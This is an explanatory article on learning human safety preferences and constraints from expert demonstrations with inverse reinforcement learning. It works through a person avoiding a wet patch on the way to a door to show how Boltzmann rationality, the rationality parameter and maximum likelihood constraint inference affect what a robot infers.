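# Learning human safety preferences from expert demonstrations: what the rational-actor assumption can and cannot capture

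## What a robot learns from watching people avoid danger

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning that use people's actions to infer what they want. These methods take demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the situations a person was in and the actions they took, and search for a goal that would make those actions sensible. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives two uses for the inferred goal. A robot can pursue the same goal itself, or use it to better predict what the people around it are about to do.

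Much of what people want is to avoid danger. A cyclist steers round a pothole, and a driver on loose gravel keeps well inside the edge of the track. This behaviour is evidence of their safety preferences, meaning what they avoid, how bad they think it is and how much chance of it they accept. Inferring those preferences requires the rational-actor assumption that people choose the actions that best serve their goals, given what they believe. McPherson (2022), in *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, argued that machines can learn human concerns about safety and risk by fitting a rational-actor model to expert demonstrations, but that people differ in how they apply the same safety rule.

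### Why not write the rules down?

Factory robots mostly don't need a model of what people consider dangerous, because engineers put a barrier around the machine or install a shut-off that stops it when somebody comes near. Scobee points out that this cannot work for a hospital robot or a car, which is designed to operate among people, and that programming such a machine by hand for everything it might encounter ranges from daunting to impossible.

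Designers can instead give the robot a reward function, a formula that scores what it does, and let it learn by trial and error which behaviour scores well, but someone still has to write the formula. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that this is hard for driving, because the designer must specify exactly how to trade off the different things a driver wants. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no definition of safety in the road-vehicle standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF that a designer could turn into a reward. The formulas it surveys penalise collisions but do not reward driving carefully when the risk is high.

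Hand-written penalties can also be badly wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) takes a set of published driving rewards and calculates, for each, the collision rate at which driving scores the same as safely staying still. Even under the most cautious of these rewards, driving would score better than staying still for a driver who crashes 2000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 and 17. Heavy penalties for early crashes may teach a learner never to drive, but the paper argues that the penalty can start small in training and grow to its proper weight, so the final reward doesn't need to be lenient.

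Experts who are asked for the rules, on the other hand, leave things out because long practice has made the skill automatic. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a study of surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening the airway, starts from this observation. Questions about probability are even harder to answer. McPherson cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how badly people reason explicitly about odds, and argues that an expert's practised choices draw on long experience of how often things go wrong. This is more a reason to try demonstrations than a finding about them, and McPherson leaves to future work how far the same distortions shape what experts do.

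One could also record when a supervisor steps in to stop a robot. Scobee, who helped develop such a method, notes that it yields information only when the supervisor already thinks the situation is unsafe. But a demonstration can show what a person was avoiding even if it is safe and successful throughout.

### The walk to the door as a decision problem

Suppose a person wants to reach a door. The direct route takes 4 steps and passes a wet patch on the floor, which the person has a 1 in 10 chance of stepping in. Even if that happens, the person still arrives in 4 steps. Another route is dry but takes 6 steps. The person takes the dry route.

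Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four main parts. The states are the situations the person can be in, here the spots on the floor where they might stand, including the wet patch. The actions are what they can do in each state, such as step forward or step to the left. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. The reward is a number attached to each state and action, and it is higher the more the person wants them.

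A trajectory is one run through the process: state, action, next state, next action, and so on to the end. A demonstration is a trajectory that a real person produced. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action available there. An ideal planner follows the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

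where s is a state, a an action, r the reward, and E the average over the ways that chance may turn out. (For long tasks researchers often count later rewards for less; a short walk does not need that.) If each step has a reward of −1 and nothing else matters, the direct way comes to −4 and the way around to −6. An ideal planner would go past the patch. This person did not, so something is missing from the description.

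Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem for control engineering as finding every measure of performance for which a given control rule is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it for Markov decision processes (MDPs) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and warned that many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

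Abbeel and Ng narrowed the search by treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features, that is, of measurable things in the scene. Two features will do for the walk to the door, the number of steps and the number of times a foot lands in the patch:

total reward = −(steps) − w × (wet feet).

The direct way then has an expected total of −4 − 0.1w, and the way around has −6. The way around is better if 0.1w is greater than 2, which means w is greater than 20. From one walk, IRL would infer that this person minds a wet foot more than they mind 20 extra steps.

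People seem to draw similar conclusions about one another even as infants. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed 32 infants, about 13 months old, an animated figure that jumped a shallow trench but not a medium one to reach one target, and a medium trench but not a deep one to reach another. The jumps were identical and never failed, so only the depth of the possible fall differed. The researchers then removed the trenches and let the figure choose a target. The infants looked longer when it chose the target for which it had risked less (24.6 seconds on average, against 21.5), which suggests they expected it to prefer the one for which it had risked more. The difference is modest (p = 0.039), and ten-month-olds did not succeed consistently on such tasks.

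### Four reasons to go around

The calculation above assumed that the person takes the long way because a wet foot carries a penalty. Suppose a wet foot is as bad for this person as 30 extra steps. The direct way is then equivalent to 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 7 steps on average, and the way around takes 6, so the person goes around. But a penalty can always be outweighed by enough extra steps. If the way around took more than 7 steps, this person would risk the wet foot.

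Now suppose the person has a plaster cast on one foot that must stay dry. They will not put that foot in the wet patch, however many steps it would save. The direct route carries some chance of that, so they have to go around. A constraint is a state the person will not enter, or an action they will not take, whatever the reward. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) argue that requirements such as not hitting pedestrians are more naturally expressed as constraints than as penalties.

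A less strict person might accept some chance of a wet foot, but not 1 in 10. If their limit is 1 in 20, they go around instead of taking the direct route. McPherson gives each unwanted state a limit like this, between 0 and 1. A limit of 0 is the strict constraint of the person with the cast, and a limit of 1 forbids nothing.

Alternatively, the person may barely mind a wet foot but overestimate the chance of getting one. Suppose they consider a wet foot only as bad as walking 5 extra steps, but believe the chance of one is 1 in 2. To them, the direct way is as bad as walking 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 steps, so they go around. If they knew the true chance, that figure would be 4.5 and they would walk straight past. Liu and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which a parent chases a child who is running along a cliff. Both are in danger, but the child does not know it, while the parent accepts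 it for the child's sake. An observer who looked only at the two paths could not tell who was unaware of the danger and who had accepted it.

All four people walk the same 6 steps, but they would act differently from one another if the scene changed. The table shows what each would do after one change to the original set-up, assuming the person with the mistaken belief does not notice when the chance falls.

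| Why the person went around | The way around grows to 12 steps | A mat cuts the chance of a wet foot to 1 in 50 | Someone tells the person that the chance is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wet foot costs 30 steps | Goes past | Goes past | Goes around |
| The patch is forbidden | Goes around | Goes around | Goes around |
| The limit is a 1 in 20 chance | Goes around | Goes past | Goes around |
| A mistaken belief that the chance is 1 in 2 | Goes past | Goes around | Goes past |

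A robot that only copied the long way would do well enough on this floor whichever explanation was true, but the wrong explanation could lead to mistakes elsewhere. A robot that mistakes a false belief for a prohibition will waste steps avoiding harmless floors. It is more serious to mistake a prohibition for a penalty to be weighed against distance, because the robot will then lead the person with the cast through the water once the long way gets long enough.

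### What the robot has to assume

To choose among the explanations, a robot needs a model of the person as well as a model of the floor. Its designers have to settle, or have the robot estimate, at least the following:

- The person's goal. If they also wanted to read a notice on the far wall, the long way has nothing to do with the water. The value of the goal matters too, since people accept more danger for things they care about.
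- The options they had. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates harder than 4 m/s² because of its engine. The recordings look alike in both respects, but the driver may not do the first and cannot do the second.
- Their beliefs: whether they saw the patch, what they took it for, and how likely they thought a wet foot was.
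- Their attitude to chance. They may go by the average outcome, or refuse any chance above some limit, or give the worst outcome extra weight.
- How well they plan. Perhaps they never noticed that the direct way was shorter. The usual model is a noisily rational planner, who favours better plans but sometimes picks a worse one, and with enough noise in the model a single long walk means very little.
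- Why they are acting at all. Someone who is just going to the door behaves differently from someone who walks wide of the patch to show a robot where it is.

Methods differ in what they take as given and what they try to learn. Ng and Russell assume that the behaviour is optimal and solve for the reward. Scobee and Sastry start from a known reward and look for the constraints. McPherson also estimates how much risk a person will accept and, for supervisors who watch a robot instead of acting themselves, how each of them thinks the robot moves. Any of a method's assumptions can be wrong, and the error then distorts what it learns. For example, the designers might assume everyone knows that the shine on a floor is varnish. If a visitor mistakes it for water and walks around it, the robot will infer that the visitor dislikes varnish.

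## The noisily rational planner

In the example of the walk to the door, we have so far assumed an ideal planner who never makes a mistake. The model therefore gives any route worse than the best a probability of zero, even if it is only slightly worse.

Suppose a person crosses the room five times, going around the patch on four walks and walking straight past it without thinking on the fifth. An ideal planner would always go around if a wet foot were worse for them than 20 extra steps, and always go past if it were less bad. All five walks are possible only if the penalty for a wet foot is exactly 20 steps, which makes the two routes tie. One absent-minded walk would therefore make the robot certain that the person doesn't care which way they go.

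### The Boltzmann rule

Most researchers now allow for such slips by using a noisily rational planner. The formula has the same shape as one that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann used for the energies of gas molecules, so it carries his name:

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′)).

Here ξ is a trajectory and R(ξ) is its total reward. The sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have taken, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better plans. They choose at random when β = 0, and their choices approach the ideal planner's as β grows without limit.

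Only differences in reward matter, and each extra step divides a route's odds by e^β. The formula contains β and the reward only as a product, so doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β. The size of β therefore depends on the unit of reward, which is one step in the walk to the door.

Take a person who doesn't care about the patch, so that their reward is minus the number of steps. At β = 1, the chance that they go around is

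e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.119.

The probability that such a person goes around on all five walks is 0.119⁵, or about 0.000024. If the patch is forbidden, the person has to go around, so the probability is 1. Five detours therefore favour "the patch is forbidden" over "no concern" by about 41,500 to 1. At β = 0.2, such a person goes around on any one walk with probability 0.401, and the same five detours favour the prohibition by only 96 to 1.

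| β | Chance that a person with no concern goes around | Five detours in five favour "forbidden" by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.401 | 96 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 41,500 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 530 million to 1 |

The difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the designers initially put the odds of a prohibition at 1 to 1000. After five detours, a robot that assumes β = 1 puts the odds at about 41 to 1 in favour of a prohibition, while one that assumes β = 0.2 still puts them at about 10 to 1 against. Both robots have observed the same five walks and differ only in how good they assume the person is at finding the short way to a door. That assumption determines how strongly the detours count as evidence of a safety preference.

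### Where the exponential comes from

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that several groups with different motivations arrived at this rule at about the same time. The oldest of the usual justifications comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. It follows that each option has a fixed weight and that people choose it in proportion to that weight. The exponential form requires a further assumption, that the odds depend only on the difference in reward between the two options. The odds of choosing a 4-step route over a 6-step one, multiplied by the odds of choosing the 6-step route over an 8-step one, must equal the odds of choosing the 4-step route over the 8-step one. So the odds have to multiply when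 the reward differences add, which is what an exponential does.

Economists have a different explanation, called random utility, in which people always pick the option that seems best. How good an option seems is its true reward plus an error that varies from one occasion to the next. If the errors are independent and follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, each option seems best exactly as often as the Boltzmann rule predicts. Larger errors correspond to a lower β. The choice of curve matters little when the options are close in reward and more when one is much worse. If the way around took 10 steps, a person with no concern and β = 1 would take it with probability 0.0025. With normally distributed errors of the same spread, the probability is about 0.0005, so a single detour would be roughly five times stronger evidence that something was wrong with the floor.

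In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues derived the Boltzmann form in a third way, by maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Among all the distributions that match the demonstrations in average number of steps and average number of wet feet, the one with the highest entropy has this form. According to McPherson, the purpose is to stay agnostic about whatever the chosen features leave out. This justification concerns what an observer is entitled to assume, so it would hold even if the person had reasons for every step, provided the observer had no access to them.

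The rule also follows if thinking takes effort. Suppose the person would choose at random without any thought, and each unit of departure from randomness (measured as relative entropy) takes as much effort as 1/β steps. At β = 1, choosing at random takes 5 steps on average and no thought. Always taking the direct route takes 4 steps plus thought equivalent to 0.69 steps, for a total of 4.69. Going around 12% of the time takes 4.24 steps on average plus thought equivalent to 0.33 steps. This gives the lowest possible total, 4.57, so on this view an occasional needless detour is sensible. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) uses an equivalent formula, in which the planner maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

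These explanations all lead to the same equation but imply that β changes under different conditions. If the noise comes from misjudging routes, β should fall when the routes are hard to compare. If it comes from the cost of thinking, β should fall when the person is tired or distracted. If it only reflects what the observer left out, adding a good feature to the model should raise β, even though the person has not changed. A designer who estimates β on an easy practice task and then uses it to interpret behaviour near a hazard is relying on one of these explanations. People may well concentrate harder when they could get hurt, so the estimate may not apply there.

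### Near-copies of the same route

Luce's assumption fails when some of the options are nearly the same. Suppose the designers redraw the floor on a finer grid, with three 6-step ways around the patch that differ by the width of a tile. The formula counts these as three separate options, so the chance that a person with no concern takes one of them rises from 0.119 to 0.289, even though neither the person nor the water has changed. Five detours now favour a prohibition by about 500 to 1 instead of 41,500 to 1.

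This is a serious problem for robots because trajectories through open space have many near-copies. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) replaces the Boltzmann rule with one that accounts for how similar trajectories are, so that a cluster of near-copies does not gain probability merely by being numerous. In the paper's example of a choice between passing on the left and passing on the right, adding more options on the right sharply lowers the Boltzmann probability of going left, and the new rule avoids this. The paper also tests the rule on learning from people's demonstrations for a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom. The designer still has to decide what makes two routes similar. Two paths a few centimetres apart are near-copies on a dry floor, but not if one of them crosses the edge of the water.

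### Luck that nobody chose

The formula for P(ξ) assumes that the person can choose any trajectory. This holds when each action has one certain result, because choosing the actions then determines the trajectory. But a person who walks past the patch may end up with a dry foot or a wet one, and can't choose between those outcomes.

If a person finds a wet foot as bad as 30 extra steps, the three possible trajectories have rewards of −4 (past the patch and dry), −34 (past the patch and wet) and −6 (around). At β = 1, the formula gives walking past and staying dry a probability of 0.881 and going around 0.119. It gives a wet foot a probability of less than one in ten trillion, even though one in ten people who walk past the patch gets a wet foot, because it treats staying dry as something the walker can choose. Multiplying each trajectory's weight by the chance of its outcome barely helps,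 raising the probability of going around to only 0.131.

No penalty for a wet foot, however large, could explain a person who always goes around, because the dry walk past is still on the list of trajectories. Ruling out every trajectory that enters the patch fails too, because the dry walk past never enters it. Ghosal and colleagues point out more generally that a person cannot select a whole trajectory in advance, because each action responds to the chance outcomes so far. For this reason, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, restrict the original maximum entropy method to deterministic systems, along with the constraint method that Scobee and Sastry built on it.

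Ziebart published a repair in 2010, the principle of maximum causal entropy. It spreads probability only over the person's actions, and at each step it conditions only on what chance has already revealed. The result is a set of equations known as the soft Bellman equations, after the Bellman equations that ordinary planning uses to work out the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it:

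Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s))).

Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward r(s, a) plus the average value of the next state s′. The next state's value is averaged because the person cannot choose how chance turns out. V(s) is the value of being in state s. The logarithm of the sum makes it a smoothed version of the largest Q available there, and it approaches the true maximum, which an ordinary planner would use, as β grows. π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a, and subtracting V(s) makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to 1. The calculation starts at the end of the task and works backwards. The probability of a demonstration is then the product of π over its steps.

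For the person who minds a wet foot as much as 30 steps, walking past has Q = −4 − 0.1 × 30 = −7 and going around has Q = −6. At β = 1, V is −5.69 and the chance of going around is exp(−6 + 5.69), or about 0.73. The model now correctly predicts that this person will go around on most walks.

The probability that this person takes the detour on all five walks is 0.21, compared with 1 if the patch is forbidden, so the walks favour the prohibition by less than 5 to 1. At β = 0.2 the ratio rises to 20 to 1, because a more error-prone planner who merely disliked the water would probably have gone past it at least once. Assuming less skill therefore weakens the evidence that the person cares about the patch at all, but strengthens the evidence that the patch is forbidden and not just unpleasant.

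The value of −5.69 is better than the value of either route because the smoothed maximum rises with each available action, even a bad one. McPherson and colleagues call the likeness to ordinary planning coincidental, since the equations come from tracking the terms that make the probabilities add up to 1. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses a common alternative, in which the person may make a mistake now but values each action as if they would act perfectly afterwards.

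Both versions assume that people plan without allowing for their own future slips. If someone keeps well back from a ledge because they know they are clumsy, either model will infer an unusual dislike of ledges. Designers can avoid this by including the clumsiness in the transition probabilities. McPherson and colleagues do something similar in their simulated grid, where each move has a 1 in 10 chance of going in a random other direction.

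### How good a planner to assume

Many papers omit β, which implicitly sets it to 1, or choose its value by rule of thumb. In the walk to the door, one could measure β by having the same person choose between a 4-step route and a 6-step route on a floor that is dry throughout. If they take the longer route about one time in eight, β is about 1. Ghosal and colleagues use a similar method, fitting β to how people act when asked to pursue a known reward.

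The first test of this method used simulated people in a grid of coloured squares. For each simulated person, β was fitted from five responses to each of four known rewards. The robot then saw five responses to an unknown reward, and the test measured how much it lost by acting on its guess of that reward. With the fitted β, the robot did about as well as with the true value. When the simulated people were very noisy, it did much better than with β = 1.

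Overestimating the demonstrator's skill did more damage than underestimating it. If β is high, a single mistake is strong evidence against the person's true reward. Suppose the person with no concern goes around once by accident. The detour is 2 steps worse than the direct route, so its probability under their true reward is at most exp(−2β). This bound is 0.135 at β = 1 but only 0.000045 at β = 5, so a robot that assumes β = 5 will favor almost any other explanation for the detour.

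Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with a method that considers a range of possible rewards instead of choosing one. They simulated experts at four levels of β, from nearly random to optimal, and trained the robot on each expert under each of the four assumed values of β, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 repetitions. With little data, the robot did best when it assumed a lower β than the expert's true value. With more data, assuming the correct value mattered more, though a slight underestimate was still safer than an overestimate. The test is in the paper's supplement, which may not have been peer reviewed, and it measures how well the robot predicts the best action, not whether it infers the correct reward.

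A robot that underestimates β will overestimate how much a person minds a danger they usually avoid, and underestimate how much they mind one they usually accept. Suppose somebody goes around the patch on four walks out of five. The penalty w that best fits those walks satisfies β(0.1w − 2) = log 4, which gives 23 steps at β = 5, 34 at β = 1, and 89 at β = 0.2. A robot that assumes the person is careless has to infer a stronger dislike of water to explain why they still go around so often. If they go around only once in five walks, the best penalty at β = 1 is 6 steps. At β = 0.2, even a person who didn't mind water would go around more often than that, so the best-fitting penalty is negative, which means the robot infers that the person enjoys getting wet.

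This also limits Ghosal and colleagues' proof in support of low β values. They argue that if the person is an ideal planner, no reward fits the data better than the true one, whatever β the robot assumes. But the proof leaves out the sum over alternatives in the Boltzmann rule, which also depends on the reward. For example, an ideal planner with a true penalty of 30 goes around every time, but at an assumed β of 1, a penalty of 300 fits those walks better. Their simulations still support erring toward a low β if the aim is to act well, and a designer can reduce the exaggeration by treating extreme penalties as unlikely from the start.

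Another option is to infer skill and preferences together. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues simulated people with different priorities and skill levels steering a robot through areas to avoid, slow zones, busy zones and preferred roads. (Their β is a temperature, the inverse of the β used here.) Fixing the skill at a wrong value gave errors about 100 times as large as inferring it. This was a harsh test, because the wrong value always came from a different skill group, such as a novice's value for an expert. Five demonstrations were usually enough to identify someone's skill group, while estimating their priorities well took about fifteen.

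Inferring skill and preferences jointly only works if there is a way to tell skill apart from strength of preference. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues did this by fixing the total size of the preference weights. They also simulated people with the same family of planners that the robot's model used, which helps the method. When the robot's candidates didn't include a person's true skill and priorities, the error grew about sixfold.

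Skill also depends on what the robot asks people to do. Choosing the better of two recorded motions is easier than steering a robot arm. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but not from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, because the default of β = 1 led it to give too much weight to the demonstrations and too little to the comparisons. The test was small and used a grid game, but it would be easy to repeat on a task with real hazards.

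In their simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations for noisy people, even when both types of feedback had the same β, while demonstrations were more informative for skilled people. A noisy demonstrator can produce many poor trajectories, whereas a comparison offers only two options. The practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons may therefore be the wrong order for novices.

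A single β also can't distinguish poor planning from poor execution. Separating them would help on the wet floor, where a person may firmly intend to go around and still wobble on the way. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) does this by applying the Boltzmann rule twice, once to the choice of plan and once to the motion that carries it out. The robot watches one to three demonstrations, a vision-language model generates possible intentions, and a planner scores how rational the demonstrations would have been under each one. The robot succeeded more often in new scenes than systems without this scoring, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. This shows that scoring rationality is useful, but not that people's mistakes follow an exponential curve, because the other systems had no model of rationality.

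Some errors are systematic rather than random. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β partly compensated for short-sighted planning but did not help when people were too optimistic about their luck.

### When the person stops fitting the model

A robot can also use β to judge how far to trust its own predictions. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, have the robot predict people's movements with a Boltzmann planner, but treat β as unknown and revise it while the person moves. After each action, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

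new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × P(observed action | β).

When the person acts as predicted, the robot gives more weight to high values of β, and its predictions become narrower. It gives more weight to low values if the person does something that is a poor choice under the model. Its predictions then spread out, so it leaves the person more room.

Suppose a robot hasn't detected the wet patch and expects people to take the shortest way to the door. It assigns a 90% probability to β = 2 and 10% to β = 0.2, which gives a detour about a 6% chance. After one person walks around the patch, the probability of β = 0.2 rises to 71%, and the predicted chance of another detour rises to 29%. The update doesn't explain why the person turned, but the robot can no longer assume that the longer route will stay empty. The update would be of little use if it lagged behind the walker, and *Fast Confidence-Aware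 Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) addresses the speed of such predictions.

In this use, a low β can mean either that the person plans badly or that they are planning well around water that is missing from the robot's model. The difference hardly matters for avoiding a collision, since the robot should keep its distance either way. But a robot that is trying to learn what people avoid would discard its evidence if it treated every detour as noise.

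Repeated detours count against the noise explanation, because noise would make people's choices vary. With two routes, even a person who chose completely at random would have only a 1 in 32 chance of taking the detour five times out of five. Lowering β can therefore reduce the odds in favour of a prohibition from 41,500 to 1, but never below 32 to 1, and each further detour doubles that minimum.

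## Inferring forbidden states and actions

Carelessness can hardly explain five detours out of five, but so far the designers have had to guess for themselves that people were avoiding the wet patch. A real room has hundreds of places where nobody stepped, and most of them are harmless. Scobee and Sastry's method, maximum likelihood constraint inference, searches these places for the ones people avoided on purpose.

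The robot needs demonstrations and a model of the task that includes the reward but not the unknown constraints. The reward can be generic, such as finishing quickly, or the designers can learn it by ordinary IRL from recordings made before the hazard appeared. For the walk to the door, they could score each path by its number of steps, or watch how people cross the room when the floor is dry.

A candidate constraint forbids a state (such as one square of the floor), an action (stepping diagonally) or a feature (wetness). The choice affects what the robot does elsewhere. If the constraint forbids only one wet square, the robot will still walk through a puddle in the next room.

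### Scoring a candidate

The method assumes that people choose trajectories by the Boltzmann rule, with β absorbed into the unit of reward. Each trajectory ξ then has a weight of exp(R(ξ)). Let Z(C) be the total weight of all the trajectories that respect a candidate constraint C. If all N demonstrations respect C, their probability is

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N.

If even one of them violates C, the probability is zero.

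The numerator is the same for every candidate constraint. A constraint can therefore make the demonstrations more probable only by shrinking the denominator, Z(C), which it does by ruling out trajectories that people could have taken but didn't. The best constraint rules out the undemonstrated trajectories with the greatest total probability.

We can compare candidate constraints using F, the ratio of Z(C) to the total weight with no constraint. F is the probability that a planner who didn't know about the constraint would respect it anyway. Adding the constraint makes each demonstration 1/F times as likely.

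In the walk to the door, forbidding the patch rules out any step that might land in it, leaving only the detour. The total weight falls from e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶ = 0.0208 to e⁻⁶ = 0.0025, so F = 0.119 and each detour becomes 8.4 times as likely. Over five detours, these factors multiply to the ratio of 41,500 to 1 calculated earlier.

F comes entirely from the model of the task. The demonstrations affect the ranking only by removing the places people went from the list of possible forbidden states, and a single visit removes a place permanently. If somebody walks across the patch once without thinking, the robot has to conclude that the patch is not forbidden, even if it has also recorded a thousand detours around it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that every demonstration must be free of violations, and they leave a version that tolerates violations to future work.

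A related difficulty is that a careful person may still slip by chance. Scobee and Sastry suggest assuming that somebody has already discarded the recordings that ended badly, and adjusting the model's probabilities to match. McPherson and colleagues instead compute F from the soft Bellman equations, as exp(V_C − V₀), where V_C and V₀ are the values of the starting state with and without the constraint. One backward pass gives F for every candidate, and computing time grows no faster with task size than in the deterministic method. This F can be somewhat lower than the probability described above, because the equations average the logarithm of that probability over random outcomes.

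The robot also can't tell from a low F where the danger is. The direct route to the door crosses several squares, and a person who always goes around steps on none of them. Forbidding any one of those squares blocks the same 4-step route, so they all have F = 0.119. The robot can't tell whether the forbidden square is the one by the water or the dry one before it until it sees somebody cross the dry one on the way to somewhere else.

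### Knowing when to stop

F cannot exceed 1, so forbidding a state that nobody visited never makes the demonstrations less likely. If the designers allow every combination of states and actions as a candidate, the method will always choose the one that forbids everything people did not do. The robot could then only repeat what they did.

Scobee and Sastry consider a few ways to prevent this. Designers can restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints, or penalise large sets of constraints, although the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of squares. They adopt a greedy method, which adds the single constraint with the lowest F, recalculates F for the rest given that constraint, and repeats. They prove that this method removes at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

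Recalculating F matters because constraints overlap. Once the robot has forbidden one square on the direct route, a planner has no reason to step on the others, so their F rises to nearly 1 and the robot leaves them unmarked. The method therefore tends to mark only enough of a hazard to block the routes a planner would otherwise take. This is enough for the demonstrated task, but a robot coming from another direction could enter the unmarked part.

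Scobee and Sastry stop the search when the next constraint would reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by no more than a set threshold, for which they chose 0.1. The KL divergence measures how far the model's predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one. The reduction equals the average gain in the log probability of a demonstration, which is log(1/F). With a threshold of 0.1, the search therefore accepts a constraint only if F is below 0.905, meaning that a planner unaware of the constraint would violate it in at least about one run in ten.

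The table applies this to the wet patch and to two constraints from a simulated test by McPherson and colleagues.

| Constraint | F | Each demonstration becomes more likely by | 100 demonstrations become more likely by | Reduction in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wet patch | 0.119 | 8.4 times | about 10⁹² times | 2.13 |
| First constraint in the simulated test | 0.29 | 3.4 times | about 10⁵⁴ times | 1.24 |
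| A constraint exactly at the threshold | 0.905 | 1.11 times | 22,000 times | 0.10 |
| False constraint in the simulated test | 0.96 | 1.04 times | 59 times | 0.04 |

The simulated test used 100 demonstrations by a noisy planner crossing a grid from the bottom left to the bottom right. The algorithm first inferred a constraint on a square directly between the start and the goal, which an unconstrained planner would have avoided only 29% of the time. This constraint was true, as was the fifth. The sixth, for which McPherson reports an F of 0.96, was false and lay just outside the area the demonstrations covered.

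A threshold of 0.1 would have rejected that false constraint, although the demonstrations appear to favour it by 59 to 1. These odds are misleading because the search picks out whichever squares the demonstrators happened to miss. If an unconstrained planner would enter a particular square in 4% of runs, the chance that 100 runs all miss it is only about 1.7%. But a grid has many such squares, so the chance that the runs all miss at least one of them is higher.

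Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence partly because, unlike the raw probability, it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. But the number should matter. If F is 0.9, one demonstration is almost no evidence for a constraint, while 100 are strong evidence, yet the rule gives the same result in both cases. If the designers instead gave each candidate prior odds of 1 to 1000 and required the demonstrations to overcome them, F would have to be below 0.25 with five demonstrations, but only below 0.93 with 100.

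### A simulated grid and sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid. The simulated planner had to take the shortest path from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, moving one square at a time in any of eight directions. Some squares also had a green or a blue feature. The true constraints included states, actions and features, and the algorithm received 100 demonstrations but no information about which kind of constraint to look for.

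It correctly inferred constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which is almost directly away from the goal. A planner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was weak evidence of a ban.

They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, repeating each setting ten times. Lowering the threshold increased the share of false constraints, and adding demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the data closely, but many of its constraints were false. A designer therefore can't judge the constraints by how well they fit the demonstrations used to infer them.

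The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares. They learned the reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle, then looked for squares that people avoided once it was there.

The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the space. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, but the ones it marked left little reason to enter the others. It also marked three squares outside the obstacle. A lower threshold might have filled in the missing squares, at the risk of adding more false ones.

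This is encouraging but limited evidence. People walk around an object on the floor whether or not they consider it dangerous, so the test shows that the method can locate something people avoid, but not that it can recover a safety preference. The volunteers also had only one start, one goal and one obstacle, which was in their way. Asking people to cross a floor with an open gap that they could step over would be a harder test.

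The recordings of the empty space were important because the method attributes any unexplained detour to a constraint, so a mistake in the reward can produce a false constraint. If the person goes around the patch to read the notice on the far wall, a robot that counts only steps will infer a prohibition. If the designers had first watched the person cross the dry floor, they would have seen the same detour there. The recordings also remove the need to measure β separately.

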